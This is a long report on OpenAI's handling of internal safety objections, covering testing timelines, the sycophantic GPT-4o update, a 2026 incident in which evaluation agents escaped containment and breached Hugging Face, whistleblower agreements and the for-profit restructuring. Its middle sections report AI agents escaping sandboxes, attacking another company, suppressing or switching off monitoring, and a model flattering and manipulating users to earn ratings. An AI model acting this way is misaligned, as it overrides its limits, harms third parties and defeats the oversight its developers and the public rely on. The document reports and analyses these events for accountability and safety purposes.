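Complaints continued after OpenAI promised more testing time. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that the company had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarises the report, which also described fewer resources and less thorough tests. The report concerned o3, a successor to o1. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, and sources said the company was now hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

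One person testing o3 called OpenAI's cuts to safety tests "reckless". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* also quotes a tester's view that this was a time to be more cautious, not less. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, said OpenAI had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

The testers had good reason to think that time mattered. They found some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly (2025), so a one-week test would have missed them. The comparison is not quite fair to OpenAI, because by 2025 testers knew better what to look for and could automate more tests. But o3 was also more capable, which gave them more to test.

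None of these summaries describes OpenAI's leaders refusing a tester's request for a particular extension, so the *Financial Times* report is weaker evidence of an override than the GPT-4o case, but better evidence that the problem continued after OpenAI said it would fix it.

### The update that flattered users

Two weeks after that report, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI gave an unusually frank account of how it came to overrule its own testers.

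The mistake began in training. OpenAI adjusts an existing model by having it write answers, scoring them, and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

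OpenAI then checked the update in four ways:

- **Automated tests** of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- **Safety evaluations** could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- **A/B tests**, which compare versions of a model on a small number of users, suggested that people liked the update.
- **Hand testing** by experienced staff produced the only warning. Some of them said that the model "felt" slightly off.

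OpenAI chose to launch an update with good metrics rather than hold it back over its testers' misgivings. In effect, it followed a rule that a tester's hunch could not stop a launch if the metrics supported it. That rule makes sense when the metrics cover whatever the hunch is about, but here they did not. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and its A/B tests were misleading. They counted thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn, so a model could do well by flattering people without becoming more helpful.

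Critics disagreed about OpenAI's biggest mistake. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought it was trusting the metrics over the testers. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company had not run the right tests. A sycophancy test would have been the easier remedy, and Anthropic had developed one in 2022. But it would detect only sycophancy, whereas testers with the power to delay a launch might also catch problems nobody has thought to measure.

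OpenAI may also have understated how much its testers knew. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reported that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the update too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Both accounts can be true if the testers used the word on Slack but not in their test reports. According to four employees, users with the new version were also more likely to return to ChatGPT every day, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to prefer it.

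Users complained at once. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restored version was also one of the updates Altman had publicly called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI kept it because the company did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding.

This was a mild override, since nobody has reported that the testers asked OpenAI to cancel the launch. The company admitted that shipping the update was "the wrong call" and promised that it would now treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was the testers' judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hand testing and sometimes let volunteers try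 a model early. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI follows the new rule, because they would not normally hear about an update that it blocked.

### Two employees ask for better monitoring

The warnings of 2026 concerned what models might do while OpenAI was still testing them. On 29 September The New York Times published a story by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, which The Straits Times reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*. The story reported that two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests of their abilities. Executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no new security protocols.

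According to the employees, the executives heard the objection, gave the release schedule as their reason and went ahead, so "overrode" is more accurate than the headline's "ignored". The reporters saw messages from the time in which the employees raised their concerns, which are strong evidence. The claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the employees' word.

The full story, which DT Next also carried, describes a longer dispute. Two employees said staff had spent months raising concerns about testing and had also asked about vulnerabilities in the software OpenAI used for day-to-day safety. They said leaders dismissed the questions or acted too slowly. Employees said Greg Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. The Times did not say which executives had answered the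 emails.

Outside researchers met some of the same resistance. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" the researchers had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. His first reaction suggests that OpenAI did not always welcome bad news about its security, but it is only indirect evidence of how executives treated their own staff.

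Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. In the Times's account, he neither disputed the emails nor explained the executives' answer. The Times disclosed in the story that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The story did not report that the two employees were punished, but it appeared before OpenAI dismissed researchers in October for allegedly mishandling information.

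### The breach and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents got out of their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI. OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public* reports that the company promised better-isolated testing environments, tighter controls on agents and more spending on ways to intervene quickly when they misbehave. Some of this resembles what the two employees had wanted, but OpenAI presented it as a response to the breach.

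California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how carefully it worked. The state blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. These allegations are untested, and the state makes them "based on information and belief".

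California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped. Ignoring the signs would mean that OpenAI knew about them and went ahead, while missing them could mean that nobody was watching, which is what the two employees had complained about.

The state also alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. It wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. By 17 November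 no court had ruled on either claim.

Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He has a point, since Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped testing environments and attacked other systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought other companies were not much better but still called this partly "an OpenAI-specific problem", which he blamed on the company's poor security and careless training. Similar failures at other companies also do not explain why OpenAI's executives turned down a request for better monitoring.

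If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents, which might include the employees' emails and the executives' reply. The state's lawyers say OpenAI has so far answered their subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. The Attorney General's office has also invited anyone with relevant information to come forward, which gives OpenAI employees somewhere outside the company to take a complaint.

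### Would monitoring have prevented the breach?

Whether monitoring would have stopped the attack depends partly on what the two employees wanted, and the Times described their complaint without giving a detailed plan. Monitoring could mean keeping records for someone to read later, which alone would not have stopped the attack. It could also mean alerting a person while the agents are working, or stopping agents automatically when they do something forbidden.

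Live monitoring would have had a real chance of stopping the attack, or at least shortening it. OpenAI has admitted that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations. California says the attack lasted about two and a half days, so someone checking on the agents once a day would have had at least two chances to notice it.

But OpenAI had already noticed warning signs in June and early July and continued its cyber evaluations, so staff might have dismissed another alert too. An alert that agents were attacking another company would have been harder to dismiss, but it would have come after the breach had begun.

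The agents might also have defeated the monitors. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In September its latest model had got past recently added safeguards, and a review found other unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models. These failures came after the breach, so they do not prove that the agents in July could have done the same, but they make it hard to assume that monitoring would have worked.

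Better monitoring would therefore probably have shortened the attack, and might have prevented it if someone had acted on the first signs of escape. Keeping the agents off the internet altogether would have required a more secure testing environment. According to the employees, the executives said only that the tests had to go quickly so that OpenAI could release its models on time, and did not question whether monitoring would work.

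## Exit agreements and the demand for a right to warn

In early 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and threatened to take away shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the practice within a week of the first press report. Some current and former employees then asked for a broader right to warn the public about AI, and OpenAI has granted only part of it. In November 2026, when California's Attorney General invited people with information about OpenAI to come forward, former employees were freer to respond than they would have been in early 2024.

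### How the exit papers worked

Piper (2024) revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published in Vox on 17 May, the day Jan Leike explained his resignation. A non-disparagement clause forbade former employees from ever criticising OpenAI. Admitting that the agreement existed also violated it, so outsiders could not tell whether a silent former employee was content or bound by contract.

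The threat concerned vested equity, the stake in the company that an employee has already earned by working there. OpenAI's papers required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested units. Lawyers normally use that term for a waiver of legal claims, so an employee who read it on joining had little reason to worry. But the release OpenAI gave departing employees was a much longer contract that included the ban on criticism.

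According to a second Vox story, based on leaked documents, OpenAI also gave departing employees very little time to sign. In two cases, the exit agreements expired after seven days. The company refused one employee's request for another week and warned another, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity". After a third declined the first agreement and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI told him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, which private companies arrange so that staff can sell their equity for cash.

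Suppose a researcher leaves with vested units worth $1.5 million at the last sale price and hopes to sell a third of them each year. If she signs the exit agreement, she can expect about $500,000 a year for three years, all of which she had already earned. If she refuses and OpenAI cancels her units, she loses the whole $1.5 million. If OpenAI only shuts her out of the sales, she still has $1.5 million on paper but can't turn it into cash. Even if she thinks the chance of cancellation is only one in ten, refusing costs her $150,000 on average. In an ordinary severance deal, an employer might offer her an extra $50,000 to keep quiet, and she could turn it down without losing anything she already had.

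Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). They say OpenAI backed down because of the press coverage, and that the law would have given him little protection.

### What Altman and other executives knew

Altman apologised in a post on 18 May. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He wrote of the provision itself, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". His claim about equity may well be true, but it is a weak defence, because the threat could silence people without OpenAI carrying it out.

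Vox published the leaked documents four days later. Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign the release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement containing the ban on criticism. Altman's signature was on the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that held employees' equity. Those papers gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel a former employee's equity or stop them selling it. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know.

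The signatures are stronger evidence of what Altman knew than his apology is, but they are not conclusive. Chief executives sign long legal documents without reading them closely, and Altman could have known that OpenAI had the power to cancel equity without knowing that staff were using it as a threat. Kwon has less of an excuse, because the threat was in one plain sentence of the letter he signed. He told employees that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was "on me".

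Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who now works for its rival Anthropic, later accused Altman of lying about this. His court declaration, quoted in Fortune (2025), says that Altman "had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the company's practices and took part in them. Markov is a good witness to what Altman told employees, but proving that Altman knew it was false would take more evidence, such as an earlier email asking him about the clause.

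After the documents became public, OpenAI went well beyond Altman's first apology. It said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Outsiders could not easily check that everyone had been told, because anyone still bound by the old terms could not say so.

OpenAI refused individual requests in private but dropped the whole policy once the public learned of it. Kwon's statement suggests that his team had begun to address the problem before Vox published anything, so the company might have changed its exit documents anyway. But it had not told former employees that they were free to speak, and each new concession followed a Vox story.

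### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak duties to tell governments what they know. Employees could provide this information, they said, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. They added that ordinary whistleblower law did not help much, because it protects people who report illegal conduct and many of the risks came from conduct that was still legal.

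The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let employees raise such concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that employees protected trade secrets.
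4. They would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Once an adequate anonymous channel existed, employees would have to try it first.

Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI. Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all former employees, signed by name. Two other former employees and all four current ones signed anonymously. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, all prominent AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

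Some readers wanted more detail about what the companies had done wrong. Platformer thought the agreements criticised in the letter might explain why its charges seemed thin. That is plausible for signatories who still worked at OpenAI. It is less convincing for those who had left, because OpenAI had let them criticise it, although they still had a duty to protect confidential information.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept. An employee would have to judge whether the other channels had failed, and could be wrong about that or about the danger. Publishing details of a security flaw may also help attackers. The letter partly addresses these risks with a condition that employees avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. But if a company can punish every disclosure it considers unjustified, an employee whose board has ignored a real danger has no safe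 way to tell anyone else.

### The complaint to the SEC and OpenAI's new policy

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that unnamed whistleblowers had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company had required employees to give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards and to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities. An SEC rule prohibits using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency.

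The whistleblowers argued in their complaint that the contracts themselves were illegal. The complaint therefore avoided the problem described in the June letter, because it did not depend on a law against dangerous AI. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make whistleblower disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

OpenAI later published its Raising Concerns Policy, the reporting procedure that its Preparedness Framework relies on. The policy forbids retaliation, offers an anonymous hotline and confirms that employees may go to government agencies. Publishing it was useful because employees can show it to a lawyer and outsiders can cite it if the company breaks it.

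OpenAI has met most of the first principle. It dropped the ban on criticism and promised not to take away vested equity. In May 2024 it had not yet promised to let its critics take part in tender offers, but CNBC reported in June that the company would treat current and former employees alike.

OpenAI has only partly met the second demand. The Decoder's report on the letter mentioned the hotline and the new Safety and Security Committee, but OpenAI had announced the hotline that March, so it was not a response to the letter. Altman sat on the committee at the time, so it was an awkward place to send a complaint about him. A hotline set up by the company also falls short of a verifiably anonymous route to an independent organisation.

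The third principle is also partly met, since former employees can now give their opinions in public but may still have to withhold the facts behind them. OpenAI has not accepted the fourth. Its policy protects people who report to the company or the authorities, but a researcher who gives confidential safety information to a journalist still risks dismissal.

### What the law protects now

California was the first US state to include whistleblower protections in a law on the most advanced AI models. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold only very large models reach.

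SB 53's whistleblower rules cover employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a narrower group than the law's supporters had wanted. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened the safeguards. A programmer on an unrelated product who comes across a dangerous flaw may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking.

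A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

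The second ground may be more useful, because the largest developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it. An employee who knows that a company skipped a test it had promised to run can report it without having to show that 50 people might die.

The employee may take the information to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside researchers, which may matter to the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

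These rules would probably not cover a case like that of Shane Jones, the Microsoft engineer who objected to Copilot Designer. His complaint to the Federal Trade Commission would count as a report to a federal authority. But Jones was a software engineering lead who was not clearly responsible for catastrophic risks, and violent or sexual images would not normally meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

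For people who do qualify, SB 53 makes it easier to prove why a company dismissed them. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A vague reference to performance would probably not be enough.

There is still no equivalent federal law, but Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, and unlike SB 53, it would not be limited to staff who work on risk. Workers could report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. The last category would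 cover some of the risks that the "Right to Warn" signatories said were not yet illegal.

Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the House version had been in committee since May 2025 without a session to amend and vote on it. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the House version, joins the Democratic leadership that month, which may help.

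Broader proposals also include whistleblower protection. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* described a June 2026 draft that included it but would have suspended state laws on model development for three years. Anthropic's draft bill would also protect whistleblowers and override some state rules on disclosure and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, none of which would override stronger state laws.

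The European Union goes further than California in one respect. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers current and former workers, contractors and job applicants, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. People can report to their employer or directly to the authorities. The directive also protects them if they go public after the authorities have failed to act in time, or if they have good reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger. This protection for going public is close to the letter's fourth principle, but it covers only breaches of the law. The directive would probably be of little use to an OpenAI employee in San Francisco, who would have to challenge a dismissal under American law.

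## Former employees against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company

In April 2025, 17 former OpenAI employees signed at least one of two documents opposing a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company. Because they had already left, this was not an internal safety objection as defined here. But they based their arguments largely on what OpenAI's leaders had told them while they worked there, and they sent one of the documents to the nonprofit's board.

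### The structure OpenAI wanted to change

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised $130.5 million from donors. By 2019 its leaders thought they needed billions of dollars for computing power, so they set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and a cap limited what investors could earn. To use invented numbers, suppose an investor put in $10 million with a cap of 20 times that amount. If the stake grew to $1 billion, the investor would keep $200 million and the nonprofit would get the other $800 million.

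The open letter Not for Private Gain (2025) describes several other safeguards. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, came before their financial interests. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the business, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. If OpenAI built AGI, the nonprofit would govern it, and Microsoft would have no right to it. Under the Charter's "stop-and-assist" clause, OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and would help it instead.

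In December 2024, OpenAI formally announced a plan to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business. The nonprofit would hold shares in the corporation and fund charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

The former employees treated the conversion as a safety matter because it would change the directors' legal duties. The nonprofit's directors had to serve the mission, so they could in principle hold back a dangerous model whatever it cost investors. Directors of a public benefit corporation have to weigh the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could enforce the nonprofit's duty to the public, but only shareholders could sue a public benefit corporation for getting the balance wrong, and shareholders usually want more profit. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney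 General*, an article by a freelance journalist, reports that legal scholars could not find any case in which a court had held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for neglecting its mission.

### The twelve former employees' brief

On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reported that most of them had worked on AI safety, alignment or policy. They included Rosie Campbell, Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. Their central claim, quoted by NBC San Diego, was that giving up the nonprofit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission".

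They argued that a company controlled by shareholders could not credibly promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it instead. If another project came close to AGI, they expected shareholders to want OpenAI to race to catch up, perhaps by cutting corners on safety. They also said that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit people who worried about AI safety. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that some had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they believed the nonprofit would keep OpenAI ethical. Jan Leike, who did not sign, made a similar complaint, writing that the plan was "Not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI."

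The twelve named former employees can credibly explain why they joined OpenAI, but their accounts are weaker evidence of what its leaders intended. A recruiter could have sincerely described the nonprofit's control years before anyone planned to end it. In a declaration attached to the brief, Todor Markov went further than its main argument, calling the Charter a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic people and placed no real check on OpenAI. His job at Anthropic might have biased him, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won.

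Markov's declaration is in tension with the rest of the brief, because if the nonprofit had never been a real check, removing it would make little difference to safety. The board crisis of November 2023 partly supports his view. The directors used their strongest power, firing Sam Altman, and he was reinstated within five days. The best reply is that as long as the nonprofit kept its legal duty to the mission, the attorneys general could enforce it even if the board would not. Employees could not force them out by threatening to leave for Microsoft.

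The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to accept the brief. She said it made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions in OpenAI's motions to dismiss the case. In refusing it, she did not rule on whether the assertions were true.

### The open letter to the attorneys general

Less than two weeks after the twelve filed their brief, more than 30 people published the open letter. Fortune reported that they also shared it with the nonprofit's directors. Ten of the signatories had worked at OpenAI, and five of those had also signed the brief. The others included law professors, economists, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's Ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru.

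In their letter, the signatories asked Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California to stop the restructuring and to make sure that the nonprofit's board had enough independence, information, staff and money to stand up to executives. Both attorneys general had the legal power to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose.

Much of their argument was that the nonprofit should not sell its control at any price. OpenAI's charitable purpose is to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, and the signatories thought no sum of money would serve this purpose as well as control of a leading AI company. They compared the sale to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. The comparison works only if OpenAI is as important to AGI as the Manhattan Project was to the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had no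 well-funded American rivals in 1943, but the signatories pointed out that OpenAI was not the only American company at the frontier.

### OpenAI's case for the plan

OpenAI mainly argued that it needed capital. It said in a court filing that its structure made it harder to attract investors and staff, because all its significant competitors could offer ordinary shares. Some investors could get their money back with interest if OpenAI did not simplify its capital structure. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had the right to take back $10 billion of a $30 billion investment if the restructuring did not go ahead.

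OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta on 15 May 2025 that "many potential investors" had declined to invest because of how the company was governed. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* says this contradicts a Bloomberg report that investors had offered more money than OpenAI wanted in its October 2024 round. Both can be true, since a company can put off many investors and still attract enough others.

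OpenAI's argument that it needs capital is also partly about safety. Its Charter says the company has to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society, and a nonprofit with perfect control of a company that could not afford to train advanced models would have little influence. The open letter replied that this assumes humanity would be better off if OpenAI built AGI first. The best reason to think so was the nonprofit's duty to the public, which OpenAI wanted to remove from the business. The letter also cited OpenAI's safety record, but it overstated one item when it said OpenAI had "reneged" on its promise to devote 20% of its compute to alignment. The company still had more than two years to keep that promise.

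The need for capital also does not explain why the nonprofit had to lose control. If unfamiliar profit caps put investors off, OpenAI could remove the caps and leave the nonprofit in charge. OpenAI separately justified ending the nonprofit's control by arguing that the board could not "directly consider the interests" of the people financing the mission. According to the letter, however, directors could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so served the mission. Later events favour the critics. According to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025), SoftBank reportedly approved $22.5 billion in October 2025 on condition that OpenAI completed its restructuring, and by then the plan left the nonprofit in control.

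OpenAI also promised to create one of the best-funded nonprofits in history. The letter objected that the nonprofit would get its shares in exchange for the financial interest it already had in the business, so it might receive nothing for giving up control.

### A change of plan in May 2025

OpenAI at first responded to the former employees' brief by saying that the nonprofit "isn’t going anywhere" and that Anthropic was also a public benefit corporation. This missed the point, because the brief was about whether the nonprofit would control the business.

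On 5 May, 24 days after the twelve filed their brief, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Critics were pleased at first, but less so after studying the details. SoftBank's finance chief said that from his company's perspective "nothing has really changed". The open letter's organisers found in a follow-up that the new plan would abolish the profit caps and still endangered the other five safeguards they had listed. Tyler Whitmer, one of the organisers, welcomed the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the company's directors but called it "a far cry" from the direct control it already had.

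Although OpenAI had changed its plan, its lawyers were unfriendly to critics. In their 15 May letter to Bonta, they mentioned Musk nearly 20 times and said that arguments against the restructuring echoed those of OpenAI's competitors. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition of California nonprofits, complained that OpenAI was implying that the coalition worked with Musk while emailing the coalition's members to propose a partnership built on trust. The open letter's organisers said that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that they had taken no money from one.

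### The October 2025 settlement

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the new company. Microsoft received about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors own the remaining 47%. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the board's chair valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion and announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks (Taylor, 2025).

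The shares have no profit cap. If the company's value rose from roughly $500 billion to $5 trillion and ownership percentages stayed the same, the Foundation would own $1.3 trillion and everyone else $3.7 trillion. Under the old rules, everything above the caps would have gone to the nonprofit. To partly make up for this, the Foundation gets extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

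The attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions. The conditions preserved the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt releases, and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes this power harder to remove quietly. It requires the company and the nonprofit to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must notify California before making any important change to the committee's authority, and give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission. Senior people from the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every three months.

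In their follow-up, the open letter's organisers had suggested writing the mission's priority over profit into the company's certificate of incorporation. The rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues partly does this. The table compares the result with what the letter asked for.

| Demand in the open letter | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nonprofit keeps control | Yes. It appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
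| Mission comes before profit | Partly. The rule covers only safety and security |
| Attorneys general can enforce the duty to the mission | Partly. They still supervise the nonprofit, and California has a signed agreement |
| Cap on investors' profits | No |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No. The nonprofit has access to the company's technology |
| Stop-and-assist promise | Unclear. The company adopts the Charter's principles, but no condition specifically enforces this promise |
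| Most directors have no stake in the business | Partly. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but its board decides who qualifies |
| Staff and money for the nonprofit's board | Partly. The company must provide reasonable support free of charge |

The result on AGI is close to the opposite of what the letter asked for. Microsoft previously had no right to OpenAI's AGI, but Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI models, until 2032.

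The rule on safety is probably the objectors' most useful gain, but it works only if someone recognises that a decision affects safety. OpenAI chose GPT-4o's launch date partly to compete with Google, and the date also determined how long the safety team had for testing. If executives present a launch date to directors as a commercial matter, the directors may never apply the rule. A strong committee could insist on treating the date as a safety matter, and the state's conditions give it the authority to do so.

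At the restructuring, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, who can attend the company board's meetings as an observer. The states required a second Foundation director to leave the company's board within a year. OpenAI says that sharing directors avoids "fragmented governance". However, the Foundation's directors are supposed to dismiss the company's directors, and most of them hold both roles. California requires them to take annual training on their duty to the mission, which the company's compliance chief helps to provide.

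### How much the former employees achieved

The attorneys general probably influenced OpenAI's change of plan the most, since they could block the restructuring and the former employees could only argue against it. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, six months before the brief. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that OpenAI dropped its original plan after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Officials have a reason to claim credit, but Taylor also wrote that OpenAI had made several changes because of its talks with them.

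The former employees may have persuaded the attorneys general to ask for more. The best evidence is that the follow-up's suggestion matches the October rule on safety. But the officials' own lawyers could easily have thought of the same rule and settled for a narrower version because OpenAI refused anything broader. The brief's timing is weak evidence because so many others were objecting at once. In December 2024, the advocacy group Encode had asked to submit its own brief (Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024)), the coalition of California nonprofits had written to Bonta on 9 April 2025, and Musk was already suing.

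OpenAI's leaders therefore partly accommodated the former employees' objection only if the employees' arguments helped influence the attorneys general. The arguments probably helped a little, because former staff could tell the attorneys general what OpenAI had promised the people it hired, which few outside critics could do.

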